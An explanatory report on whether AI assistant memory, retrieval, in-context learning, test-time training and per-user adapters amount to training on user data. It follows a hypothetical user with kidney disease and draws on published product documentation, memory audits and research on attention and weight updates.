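# Does memory, retrieval or in-context adaptation count as training on user data?

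## What does it mean to train a model on someone's data?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text in reply. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing, and many companies' terms also allow them to improve their models with what customers type. Because some customers object, companies promise not to train on user data or offer a setting that stops it. Assistants have also started to store a good deal of information about their users. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* describes ChatGPT retaining details of its users and what they look up, and the programming tool Claude Code saving notes on users' preferences and feedback. Whether a promise about training covers this stored information depends on what "training" means, and people use the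 word in more than one way.

Ana, a hypothetical user, asks an assistant for a week of dinner recipes and mentions that she has kidney disease. The assistant replies with dishes low in salt and potassium. She has disclosed a sensitive fact for one small purpose, and what happens to it afterwards depends on how the product works.

### Weights and context

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as layers of connected nodes, with a weight for the strength of each connection. The weights (also called parameters, a slightly wider term) determine how the model turns an input into an output. They are set by training rather than chosen by a programmer. During training, the model processes an example, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, and the cycle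 repeats.

The first and largest round of training is pretraining. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes the task as predicting the next word from the words before it. According to Bengio and colleagues, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model is good at continuing text but bad at answering questions. Fine-tuning makes it usable through further training on a smaller set of data, such as radiological images or sample answers to common questions. In one type of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative answers and the training favours the kind they ranked higher. Both pretraining and fine-tuning change the model's weights.

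In both training and ordinary use, a model computes a probability p(y | x, θ) for every possible next token y (a token is a word or a piece of one), where x is the text so far and θ is all the model's weights. Only training changes θ. In pretraining, the text already contains the true next token, so the algorithm can compute a loss, −log p(y | x, θ), which is large when the model gave that token a low probability. The algorithm then changes θ slightly to reduce the loss. Reinforcement learning changes θ too, using a reward in place of the true token.

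When the model answers Ana, that last step does not happen. The program picks a token from the probabilities, appends it to x, and computes again until the reply is complete. This process, which engineers call inference, reads θ but never changes it.

The information about Ana's kidney disease is therefore part of x, the context. This is the text the model receives for one response, including the company's instructions, the conversation so far and anything the application adds. Anthropic's *Glossary* calls the context window, the maximum amount of such text, a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text the model was trained on. The context can strongly affect responses, so if Ana asks for a dessert three messages later, the assistant will probably leave out bananas, which are high in potassium. This is a simple case of in-context learning, in which facts or examples in the context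 change the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

Even this continuity within one conversation comes from resending text. By default, Anthropic's interface for programmers carries nothing over from one request to the next, so the programmer's software has to send the full conversation history with each new message. When Ana sends her fourth message, the model receives her first one for the fourth time.

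### Where the message can go

What happens to Ana's fact also depends on the parts of the product outside the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from the system built around it. In their example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The software around the model can put Ana's message in six places.

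1. The current context. The message has to be here for the assistant to use it at all, and its effect ends when the text drops out of the context.
2. Stored logs. The company may keep a transcript, for instance to investigate abuse. Answering does not require it. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes an arrangement for organisations under which the company stores none of the data once it has returned the response.
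3. A memory store. The application writes a short note, such as "has kidney disease", and adds it to the context of later conversations. This is persistent memory.
4. A search index. The application files her old conversations so that software can find relevant passages and place them in a new context, which is retrieval. The index often holds embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
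5. An adapter for Ana alone. This is a small set of extra weights, trained on her history and attached to a model whose main weights stay fixed.
6. The shared model. The company includes her transcript in the data for a training run, and the resulting weights serve every user.

Adapters are the least familiar item. Developers have mostly personalised assistants through the input, as in the third and fourth places, but *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) points out that one model per user becomes practical when a company stores only a small adapter for each person and shares the rest of the model. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) describe an adapter for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The adapter has 17.4 million parameters, about one per cent as many, and takes up 35 megabytes on a phone.

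Even a small adapter like this can hold a lot about its user. Chen and colleagues trained personal adapters for 19 people on the tags each had given to films, then studied what happens when the phone's maker replaces the underlying model. With the maker's generic adapter on the new model, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points in one upgrade and 12.1 in another. Retraining on the users' own tags brought accuracy slightly above its old level, which shows that the drop came from losing the personal training and not from the new models. The old adapted model also reproduced most of a user's original tags when the researchers showed it the same films again, without access to the tags. If Ana had an adapter like this, deleting her messages would not by itself delete what the adapter had learned from them.

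It is harder to say what the shared model learns from any one message. It may learn the fact itself, a general habit, or nothing anyone could detect. In *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), Engram, a company that builds memory for AI systems, gave models a fixed set of written notes about an organisation and used reinforcement learning to train them to answer questions with the notes at hand. Only the weights changed, whereas a memory feature changes the notes and leaves the weights as they are. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, and a trained model still beat an untrained one after edits to the notes amounting to 23 million tokens. Engram concludes that the models learned how to use notes, rather than just fitting to the contents of this set. The company has an interest in the result, but the advantage that remained after the edits supports its conclusion. Training on Ana's notes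 could likewise make a model better at using dietary notes in general while the fact of her illness stayed in a text file, though her data would still have changed the weights.

### The view that chatting is not training

The programmer Simon Willison gave the best-known statement of the engineer's position in *Training is not the same as chatting* (2024). He wrote it to correct people who avoided chatbots for fear of adding to the training data, and others who had spent weeks pasting documents into ChatGPT in the hope of teaching it. He argued that both groups misunderstood the mechanism, because a language model is a stateless function and each new chat starts without anything from earlier ones. He quoted Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, who said the company served its Claude 3 models from tens of thousands of identical servers that all loaded the same file, which never changed.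 With that design, Ana's message cannot alter the model while it answers her.

Willison did not dismiss users' concerns. Companies log conversations, and their terms often let them use the logs later. He singled out OpenAI's statement that it might use content to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve our Services" and said it was unclear what that meant. His argument covers only what happens while the model is answering. It leaves open whether a company will take Ana's transcript out of storage months later and fine-tune the next model on it, because nobody can tell from today's fixed model file what data will go into the next one.

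Another part of the argument is out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats, and Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, wrote that his earlier claim about what ChatGPT remembers was "not true any more", at least for paying subscribers. He had uploaded a photograph of a dog and asked for a pelican costume. The resulting picture had a large sign in the background reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that he had mentioned being there before. A chatbot's explanation of its own output is weak evidence, but Willison also got the system to print a summary of his past conversations, which included the town. Relying on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, he concluded that ChatGPT keeps such a summary up to date and inserts it into the context of every new chat.

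The two posts are consistent if two claims are kept separate: that a new chat starts from nothing, and that chatting doesn't change the model's weights. The first was true in 2024, apart from the short saved notes Willison had already described, but it no longer is. The second still holds, since the sign came from text in the context.

Loomba and Leong (2026), two lawyers at the firm ZwillGen, have since restated the position for products that do have memory. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, they write that a user's conversation "almost never" changes the underlying model directly. They divide what people loosely call memory into what a model learned in training, what is in its context now, and what the application stores for later. The division matters legally because the contents of a trained model are far more opaque than a database, which is where a saved note about Ana usually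 sits. The company can search the database and show her the note, correct it or delete it, and the law may require it to.

Loomba and Leong's scheme handles most current products well, but an adapter fits two of its categories. Ana's adapter would belong with what a model learned in training because it consists of weights, and with what the application retains because it is a file kept for one customer. The company could delete the whole file in a second, but it couldn't find the information about the kidney disease within it.

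### Three tests

Much of the disagreement about whether a practice "trains on user data" comes from people applying different tests without saying which. Three of these tests are worth distinguishing, under labels coined for this report.

Under the weights test, a company uses data for training only if it uses the data to fit a model's weights. Under the behaviour test, it does so if the data lastingly changes how the system behaves, by whatever route. Under the purpose test, what matters is whether the company uses the data for anything beyond serving the person who supplied it. Applied to Ana, they give these results:

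| What the company does with Ana's message | Weights test | Behaviour test | Purpose test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers her, then discards it | no | no | no |
| Saves a note for her later conversations | no | yes | no |
| Trains an adapter that only she uses | yes | yes | no |
| Uses it to score a new model before release | no | no | yes |
| Fine-tunes the shared model on it and other transcripts | yes | yes | yes |

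The first and last rows cause little argument. The saved note works like Willison's sign, in that a fact from an old chat changes a later answer without changing any weights. Engineers have good reason not to call this training. Bengio and colleagues define training as a process that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, and a company can check its own systems against that definition. The user's experience supports the behaviour test. Before the note was saved, Ana got ordinary recipes when she didn't mention her health, and now she gets kidney-friendly ones. She cannot see whether a text file or a weight is responsible. The behaviour test does need to define how long "lastingly" is, since context alone can change an assistant's behaviour for the length of a long conversation.

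The weights test and the purpose test give different results in the adapter row. Chen and colleagues designed their system so that nothing about the user leaves the phone. If Ana's adapter worked that way, its weights would have been trained on information about her kidney disease, but only she would benefit. Under the weights test, a company that had promised never to train on her data would have broken that promise, even though it had done nothing she is likely to have feared. The weights test is also harder to apply to newer designs. *WASP* (2026) condenses a user's history into a fixed-size set of numerical tokens, from which a second network generates the weights of that user's adapter. The test's supporters would have to decide whether generating weights from someone's history counts as fitting them to it.

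Scoring a new model is the opposite case. Suppose the company runs Ana's conversation, with thousands of others, through an unreleased model to measure how well it handles questions about diet. This adjusts no weights, and if the company only measures, it doesn't change the assistant's behaviour either. But the company has used what Ana wrote about her illness to develop a product, not to help her with dinner. Of the three tests, only the purpose test distinguishes this use from helping Ana. Its boundary is also the hardest to draw. If Ana complains that a recipe contained too much potassium, and the company uses her complaint to correct how the assistant treats kidney diets, the correction helps both her and every other patient who asks.

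## How do memory and retrieval work, and do they change the model?

A week after asking for recipes, Ana opens a new conversation and types "What can I cook tonight?" The assistant suggests a stew without potatoes or tomatoes, which are high in potassium, although she hasn't mentioned her kidneys this time. If the company has not changed the model, the information about her kidneys can only have come from the context. The software around the model had to pick it out of the first conversation, summarise it, store the summary, find it again and add it to the new context.

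### Writing a memory

A language model usually selects what to remember. ChatGPT's older memory design gives the model a tool named "bio". While answering, the model can call this tool with a short text, which the application adds to the user's list of memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI instructs the model to save preferences, recurring tasks and other facts that will be useful later, but not trivia, facts that soon expire or sensitive matters such as health, unless the user asks. Ana's message is a hard case for these rules because her illness is sensitive but is also the most useful thing to know about her when she wants help with dinner.

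The stored text is rarely the user's own sentence. Dash and colleagues found that when one person typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." When another person asked for cheap meals that would give more energy, it recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. Both notes are plausible, but each adds something the user didn't say. For Ana, "has kidney disease" would stay close to her words, while "follows a low-potassium diet" would be a guess based on one evening's request. If she had been cooking for her father, a careless summary could have recorded his disease as hers.

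The application stores the note as ordinary text under Ana's account. If it needs to search a large collection, it also stores an embedding with each text.

### Finding it again

When there are only a few notes, the application can paste all of them into every new conversation, but this stops working as the collection grows. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* says that a user's emails and photos alone exceed the context window by orders of magnitude. The application then has to choose which items to include, usually by comparing embeddings.

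A separate program with fixed weights of its own, the embedding model, computes the embeddings. Its developers have trained it so that texts with similar meanings get lists of numbers that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for a query q and a memory m is

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

Here q · m means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |q| and |m| are the lengths of the lists as arrows. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose "What can I cook tonight?" becomes (0.6, 0.8). Ana's kidney note is at (0.8, 0.6), and a note about a trip to Lisbon is at (1, 0). All three arrows have length 1, so the division changes nothing:

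- kidney note: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
- Lisbon note: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60

The kidney note points about 16 degrees away from the question and the Lisbon note about 53 degrees away. If the application retrieves only the best match, it places the kidney note's text in the context, typically between the company's instructions and Ana's question. The application uses the numbers only to select the note. The model receives a sentence about kidney disease and processes it like any other text.

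The note closest in meaning to a query may not be the most important one. Suppose Ana once mentioned that she loves banana bread, and the embedding of that note is (0.6, 0.8). That note scores 1.00, higher than the kidney note, so the assistant suggests bananas. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on AI systems with lasting memory, lists this among the risks of persistence, since irrelevant or misleading memories can crowd out better evidence. One remedy is to keep a short profile permanently in the context and use search for the rest.

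Memory can also affect what the assistant does before it answers. *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's current help page, says that ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as dietary preferences, to write better web searches. If Ana asked for somewhere to eat, ChatGPT could include her diet in the search query.

### From saved notes to "dreaming"

ChatGPT's memory began as a list. In February 2024, OpenAI announced a test with a small group in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), and it launched the feature in April. Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something, such as a toddler's love of jellyfish or a neighbourhood coffee shop, or "let it pick up details itself". OpenAI also promised to steer ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details". From September 2024, ChatGPT told users when it had updated a memory.

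The second stage, in April 2025, put Half Moon Bay into Willison's picture. A background process began going through the chat history and gathering what seemed useful, which supplemented the saved list. Willison observed later that year that the material it carried over left out the model's own replies, which made a bad answer less likely to affect the next chat.

OpenAI now calls that process the first version of "dreaming". It released a much stronger version on 4 June 2026, the same day Bonifacic (2026) reported it in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a process that learns from many conversations at once and keeps rewriting what ChatGPT has stored about the user, without being asked. In the company's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. According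 to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, users now see a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of the earlier version's bullet points.

Rewriting matters because notes go out of date, and an old note can be worse than none. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports an experiment in which the facts changed after an agent had stored them. An agent that only added new notes to old ones scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. OpenAI's own tests show the benefit of better upkeep. The Decoder reports that success at recalling facts rose from 41.5 per cent with the 2024 system to 67.9 per cent in 2025 and 82.8 per cent in 2026. The score for answers that depend on the passage of time rose from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent between 2025 and 2026. These tests measure how well ChatGPT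 uses what it knows about someone, not how often its profile contains a wrong inference or something the person would rather it had left out.

The rewriting also makes the memory harder to inspect. Users of the 2024 system could read the whole list, but the new one gives them a summary page. OpenAI says this page may omit details, including some it considers unsuitable for a summary. Ana could open the page, find nothing about her kidneys and still get kidney-friendly recipes. The early promise about health has also weakened, since OpenAI now warns on its help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if a user shares it. OpenAI turns the new memory off by default for hospitals and other ChatGPT for Healthcare customers, and tells those who enable it not to enter protected health information.

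### Claude, Gemini and Copilot

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Claude used to produce a synthesis of a user's conversations every 24 hours, and some business customers still have that version. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes the current design, in which Claude saves separate topics during the conversation. Users can open each topic as a short file and edit or delete it. On paid plans, Claude can also search old conversations by retrieval, and the search appears as a step in the chat. Claude doesn't save health information by default. The first time it declines to save a sensitive fact, it shows a notice that lets the user allow such memories. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* illustrates that setting with a gluten allergy and a request for recipes. This is close to Ana's case,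 and with the default settings she would have to mention her kidneys again.

Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* introduced a setting, on by default, under which Gemini remembers details from earlier chats. A newer feature also draws on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search for users who connect them. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini determines for each prompt whether past chats, instructions or connected apps could help. Ana might get the low-potassium stew without ever telling Gemini about her illness, because a letter from the kidney clinic is in her inbox. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* acknowledges that Gemini can make mistakes with this data. For example, it may conclude from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that a parent loves golf, when the parent goes there out of love for a son who plays.

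Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, combines saved memories with details it infers from chat history. Microsoft keeps both in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. Saved memories stay until the user deletes them, while Copilot may revise or drop the inferred details. The employer's administrators can search the folder but cannot restrict what kinds of information it stores. If Ana used Copilot at work to ask about lunch, they could find the note about her kidneys.

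### What the stored memories contain

Two research teams have studied the notes that ChatGPT's "bio" tool saved about real people. Neither team examined the profile that the background process builds, and both collected their data before the June 2026 release.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, by Dash and colleagues, uses data from 80 people who requested their ChatGPT records under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and donated them. The records came from a larger collection of 300 donors, described in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026). Its organisers gathered the data between July 2025 and January 2026 and accepted only people with at least 100 conversations, so the donors are fairly heavy users. Sixty-five of the 80 had saved memories, 2,050 in all.

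The best-known result is that ChatGPT created 96 per cent of these memories without an explicit request. The researchers searched the message before each memory for phrases such as "remember" or "note that", and found one in only 84 cases. The phrases listed in the paper are English, although 60 per cent of the donors lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed some requests, but it would have had to miss a great many to change the result substantially. Explicit instructions were the exception for these donors, which differs from how the early system is now described. OpenAI says the saved notes relied on "strong cues" such as an instruction to remember, and The Decoder wrote that the feature saved only what users explicitly told it to.

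The team used another language model, GPT-4o, to classify the contents. It labelled 28 per cent of the memories as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7 per cent as containing data in the regulation's specially protected categories, such as health and religion. The first figure is approximate, since the model's labels matched those of human annotators only 74 per cent of the time on these legal categories. Health, the most common protected category, appeared in roughly 90 of the 2,050 memories, but those belonged to 35 per cent of the participants. One memory recorded, in Italian, that the user had rheumatoid arthritis.

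The study also reports that 52 per cent of the memories contained psychological information, a broad category. One memory noted that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, and another that a user had compared their hair to a basket of bananas, which counted as non-literal communication. Nearly three quarters of the psychological memories involved desires, which included ordinary preferences.

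Most of the notes were accurate. The paper describes 84 per cent as directly grounded in what users wrote, but it measured this by matching words, and the text it searched included earlier memories. In a stricter check, GPT-4o judged whether each note followed from the conversation. It rated 77 per cent as restating or paraphrasing the user, 14 per cent as reasonable inferences, and 9 per cent as having weak support or none. Some of the unsupported notes probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see.

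*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) focuses on health and covers a larger group of users. In February 2026, 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated 179,057 conversations, and 766 of them had saved memories, 7,051 in total. A language model running on the researchers' own computers classified the conversations and the memories. The search for explicit requests covered English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings. The search still classed 95.36 per cent of the memories as automatic, so the first team's result is unlikely to have come from its choice of phrases.

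The study reports health disclosures in 21.31 per cent of the conversations and 41.11 per cent of the memories. This difference doesn't by itself show that ChatGPT picks out medical facts to keep, because 62 per cent of the health memories contain only background such as age, gender or occupation. The researchers also scored every item for privacy risk, and found some health privacy risk in about 21 per cent of the conversations and about 18 per cent of the memories. High and extreme risks make up 3.6 per cent of both. Descriptions of symptoms account for 16 per cent of the health disclosures in conversations and only 4 per cent of those in memories.

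These numbers don't support the authors' conclusion that memory disproportionately retains diagnoses. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT saves health facts about as often as they come up, despite its instructions to leave them out. That still matters, because an illness mentioned once in a long conversation becomes a saved sentence that ChatGPT can use in later ones. Zaman and Hoque also found, when they tried the feature themselves, that the "memory updated" notice didn't always appear.

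Neither audit can show what dreaming stores about people. But the share of memories that users ask for has probably not risen, because OpenAI designed the new system to work without such requests.

### Learning without changing a weight

None of these steps changes the model. The programs that write the note, find it and answer Ana all run on fixed weights, so under the weights test the whole pipeline, like a saved note, does not count as training.

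Google's tool for switching assistants is good evidence that the memory is separate from the model. Since March 2026, users have been able to ask another company's assistant for a summary of what it remembers and paste the result into Gemini. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, notes that software assembled the summary in Google's demonstration from months of passing remarks. If Ana moved her profile this way, Gemini could immediately suggest meals that suit her kidneys, because what ChatGPT had learned about her would have been transferred as text, without any model weights.

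The behaviour test, which counts a saved note as training, can seem too broad. A grocery website that remembers a customer's address also changes its behaviour lastingly, and nobody would say the customer had trained it. A reasonable reply is that the website returns exactly what the customer typed, while a synthesised profile contains statements the user never made. The software drew those statements from many conversations, applies them to questions unlike the original ones and revises them when new evidence comes in, which people ordinarily call learning.

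The resemblance shows up in the mathematics too. Write M for the text of the memory, c for a new conversation and θ for the weights, as before. Synthesis and a step of ordinary training then look like this:

- synthesis: M_new = U(M_old, c)
- training: θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old, c)

U is whatever procedure rewrites the profile. In the second line, L is the loss on the conversation, ∇L is the direction of weight change that would increase L fastest, and η is a small number that sets the step size. In both cases, experience updates something stored, and later answers depend on the result. The golf example resembles a familiar training failure in which a model learns a pattern that holds in its data for the wrong reason.

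*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* shows that fine-tuning a model and giving it examples in the context can produce similar results, though not always. Dash and colleagues tried to make publicly available models imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, either by fine-tuning each model on about 87 examples or by leaving its weights unchanged and putting ten examples in the context. Qwen2.5's notes had an average similarity to ChatGPT's real ones of 0.70 with fine-tuning and 0.68 with examples in the context, so someone reading only those notes would have had trouble telling which method produced them. A second model did slightly better with examples in the context, while a third did clearly better with fine-tuning, at 0.65 against 0.49.

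Dobson (2026), in *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI*, argues on similar grounds that memory features blur the line between learning in context and learning in weights, even though the underlying model stays the same. That is right about what users experience, but memory still differs from training in two ways. If the application leaves M out of the context, the model's probabilities return exactly to what they were, whereas removing the effect of one conversation from a trained model is harder. Ana's profile also affects only the answers that draw on it, while a change to the shared model's weights can affect the answers everyone gets.

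Retrieval without a standing profile is a less obvious case for the behaviour test. An old conversation in a search index has no effect until someone asks a question similar enough to retrieve it, which may never happen. But a fact in a model's weights can also go unused for years until someone asks the right question. If that fact counts as a lasting change in the model, an indexed conversation that the assistant can retrieve at any time seems to count as a lasting change in the system.

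## Is a system that adapts while in use being trained?

When Ana's assistant left bananas out of the dessert, it was using in-context learning. Some simplified models that learn this way are, in a precise mathematical sense, training themselves as they process their context.

### Attention as a step of training

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest case. Transformers are the networks behind today's language models, and gradient descent is how ordinary training adjusts a network's weights in small steps. The paper proves that one simplified transformer layer can give exactly the prediction that a small model would give after one step of gradient descent on the examples in the context.

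Suppose the context contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), each an input with its correct output, followed by a new input, 3. The rule is to double the input, so the right answer is 6. To learn this by training, take a model with a single weight that predicts wx for an input x. Start at w = 0 and use half the squared error as the loss:

L(w) = ½[(1w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²]

At w = 0 the gradient is (0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−10) = 1.0, and the model predicts 1.0 × 3 = 3.0, halfway to the right answer. A second step would bring the weight to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5.

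An attention layer, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier text, gets to 3.0 by another route. It computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for each earlier one. It multiplies the query by each key to see how well they match, then adds up the values in proportion to the matches. Ordinary attention first rescales the matches so that they are positive and add up to 1, a step called softmax. The simplified version, linear attention, skips that step. With the example inputs as keys, their outputs as values, 3 as the query and a scaling factor of 0.1, the result is

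0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3.0

The two results agree because both methods do the same arithmetic in a different order. Gradient descent adds 2 × 1 and 4 × 2, keeps the scaled total as a weight, and multiplies it by 3 when the new input arrives. Attention multiplies each example by 3 before adding. It never computes the weight of 1.0, so there is no new weight to keep.

That proof only shows that suitable settings for the layer exist. To find out whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on randomly generated problems of this type, each with ten examples. The trained layers made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and stacks of several layers behaved like several steps. The researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of what full transformers do.

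Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that the result is weak evidence about real language models. They objected first that the layers in such experiments are trained on the same kind of problem they are later tested on, whereas a language model learns from ordinary text and picks up in-context learning along the way. The proof also requires unrealistic weights. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion weights, more than 99.99 per cent of those that produce keys and queries would have to be zero, and in the real model far fewer are.

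Their most persuasive argument is about the order of the examples. Swapping the two examples in the calculation above doesn't change the result, since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities changed. So the model was not doing plain gradient descent on all the examples at once. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

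### Context as an implicit change of weights

Later work avoids most of these assumptions by making a different claim. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, don't ask which learning algorithm a model runs. They ask whether some change to the weights would have had the same effect as the context, and they give a formula for it. Let a be the output of the attention layer for the current token on its own, and a_C its output when the context is present. The next layer multiplies this output by a table of weights, W. The change that makes up for removing the context is

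ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / |a|²

If all of these were single numbers, say W = 2, a = 1 and a_C = 1.5, then ΔW would be 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1 = 1. The changed weight without the context gives (2 + 1) × 1 = 3, the same result as the original weight with the context, 2 × 1.5 = 3. The formula works with ordinary attention, including softmax. In a ten-layer transformer, the internal results of the two calculations differed by about a millionth.

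Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the formula to the designs current models use. They asked Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. Then they removed the request, changed the weights as the formula prescribes, and got the same forecast token for token. At the lower numerical precision common in practice, the two versions' outputs matched on 87.5 per cent of tokens, and on all of them after the researchers corrected for rounding errors.

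This answers the objection that the mathematics fits only toy models, but it doesn't support the claim about gradient descent. Goldwaser and colleagues say that the existence of an equivalent weight change doesn't mean the model carries out such a learning procedure. Dherin and colleagues rewrite their weight changes as gradient steps, but point out that any series of additions to the weights can be written that way if one is free to choose the loss. They describe the weight update as part of a computation that is "never performed on the hardware".

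So when Ana's message about her kidneys is in the context, the model answers as if someone had adjusted its weights for her, but this doesn't mean the company is training on her data. The formula holds for any prompt, even for a network with random weights that has never learned anything. If behaving as though the weights had changed counted as training, every prompt would be training data, and a company that promised not to train on user data would break that promise whenever its model answered a user.

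The implicit change also doesn't last. It depends on the current token, so Goldwaser and colleagues had to compute a new one for every token of the forecast. For the effect to outlast the context, something has to be stored. Dherin and colleagues show how it could be stored in the weights. They averaged the changes for up to 100 queries into one fixed "thought patch", which approximated the effect of the context on queries not used to make it. They tried this only on a single-layer model, but a company that saved such a patch for Ana would have changed real weights with her data.

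### Models that train as they read

In test-time training, a model's weights change during use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that treats its context as training data. The model reads about a thousand tokens, predicting each one from the text before it, and computes the same loss as in pretraining. It then takes a gradient step and reads the next thousand tokens with the new weights. A context of 128,000 tokens therefore leads to roughly 128 updates. Once the model starts writing, it trains on its own output in the same way.

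The updates change only one type of layer, and only in the last quarter of the network. Each block there has a second layer of that type that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. The researchers also had to prepare the model for these updates, so their initial training optimized the weights to predict well after the updates rather than before them.

The purpose is to process long texts with less computation. An ordinary transformer looks back at every earlier token each time it produces a new one, so it slows down as the context grows. Tandon and colleagues' model looks back only 8,000 tokens and relies on its changed weights for everything earlier. With three billion parameters and a context of 128,000 tokens, it ran 2.7 times as fast as an ordinary transformer of the same size and predicted text slightly better.

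The test-time-trained model was far worse than the ordinary transformer at recalling exact details. In one test, researchers hid a passkey in a long text and asked each model to retrieve it. Both models always succeeded at 8,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens the transformer succeeded 99 per cent of the time and the test-time-trained model 6 per cent. If Ana's assistant worked like this, her illness might still influence its suggestions late in a very long conversation, even after the assistant had lost the potassium limit her doctor gave her. Newer designs may narrow the gap. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports over 90 per cent accuracy on a passkey test at eight times the length the model had seen in training, though its largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters.

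Adding test-time training to an existing transformer requires a lot of computation. According to *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025), updating all the weights once over a context of 100,000 tokens takes as much computation as generating about 120,000 tokens. The paper's proposed method updates only the weights that produce queries.

Test-time training gives the opposite results from a saved note. It counts as training under the weights test, because the model fits its weights to Ana's messages by gradient descent. But if the company restores the original weights when the conversation ends, her messages have no lasting effect, so it doesn't count as training under the behaviour test. If the weights test were the only one used, a company could break a promise not to train on user data by using a system that retains nothing about Ana after the conversation, yet keep that promise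 while using one that stores notes about her for years.

The word "training" in a method's name isn't a reliable guide either. In many of these systems, a layer contains a small network that it adjusts during use to map keys to values. Researchers had assumed that this network memorises the context. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, tested this by reversing the direction of every adjustment, so that the small network got worse at mapping keys to values. They retrained the whole model under this rule, and it predicted text about as well as before. They then proved that a broad class of such layers amounts to a form of linear attention.

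Their proof doesn't cover Tandon and colleagues' model, which learns by predicting the text itself. Still, von Oswald and colleagues had shown that a kind of attention can count as training, and Liu and colleagues show that the reverse holds for some of what engineers call training. Anyone who applies the weights test to these systems has to decide which of the changing numbers are weights and which are the model's working memory, and the mathematics allows either description.

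### Adapters trained for one person

An adapter for a single user, unlike test-time training, is meant to last. The usual type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. To make an adapter for Ana, the company would run ordinary fine-tuning on her history but let the algorithm change only A and B. Whenever she wrote, the software would load her two tables on top of the shared ones.

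There is good evidence that such an adapter learns about the person and doesn't just benefit from extra training. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) tested adapters for individual users on seven tasks. In one task, the model predicted which tag a user would give a film, and a personal adapter raised accuracy from 36.1 to 48.8 per cent. When users were given an adapter trained on someone else's history, the gain fell from 12.7 points to 1.2. Personal adapters helped much less on the other tasks, adding less than one point on news categories and headlines.

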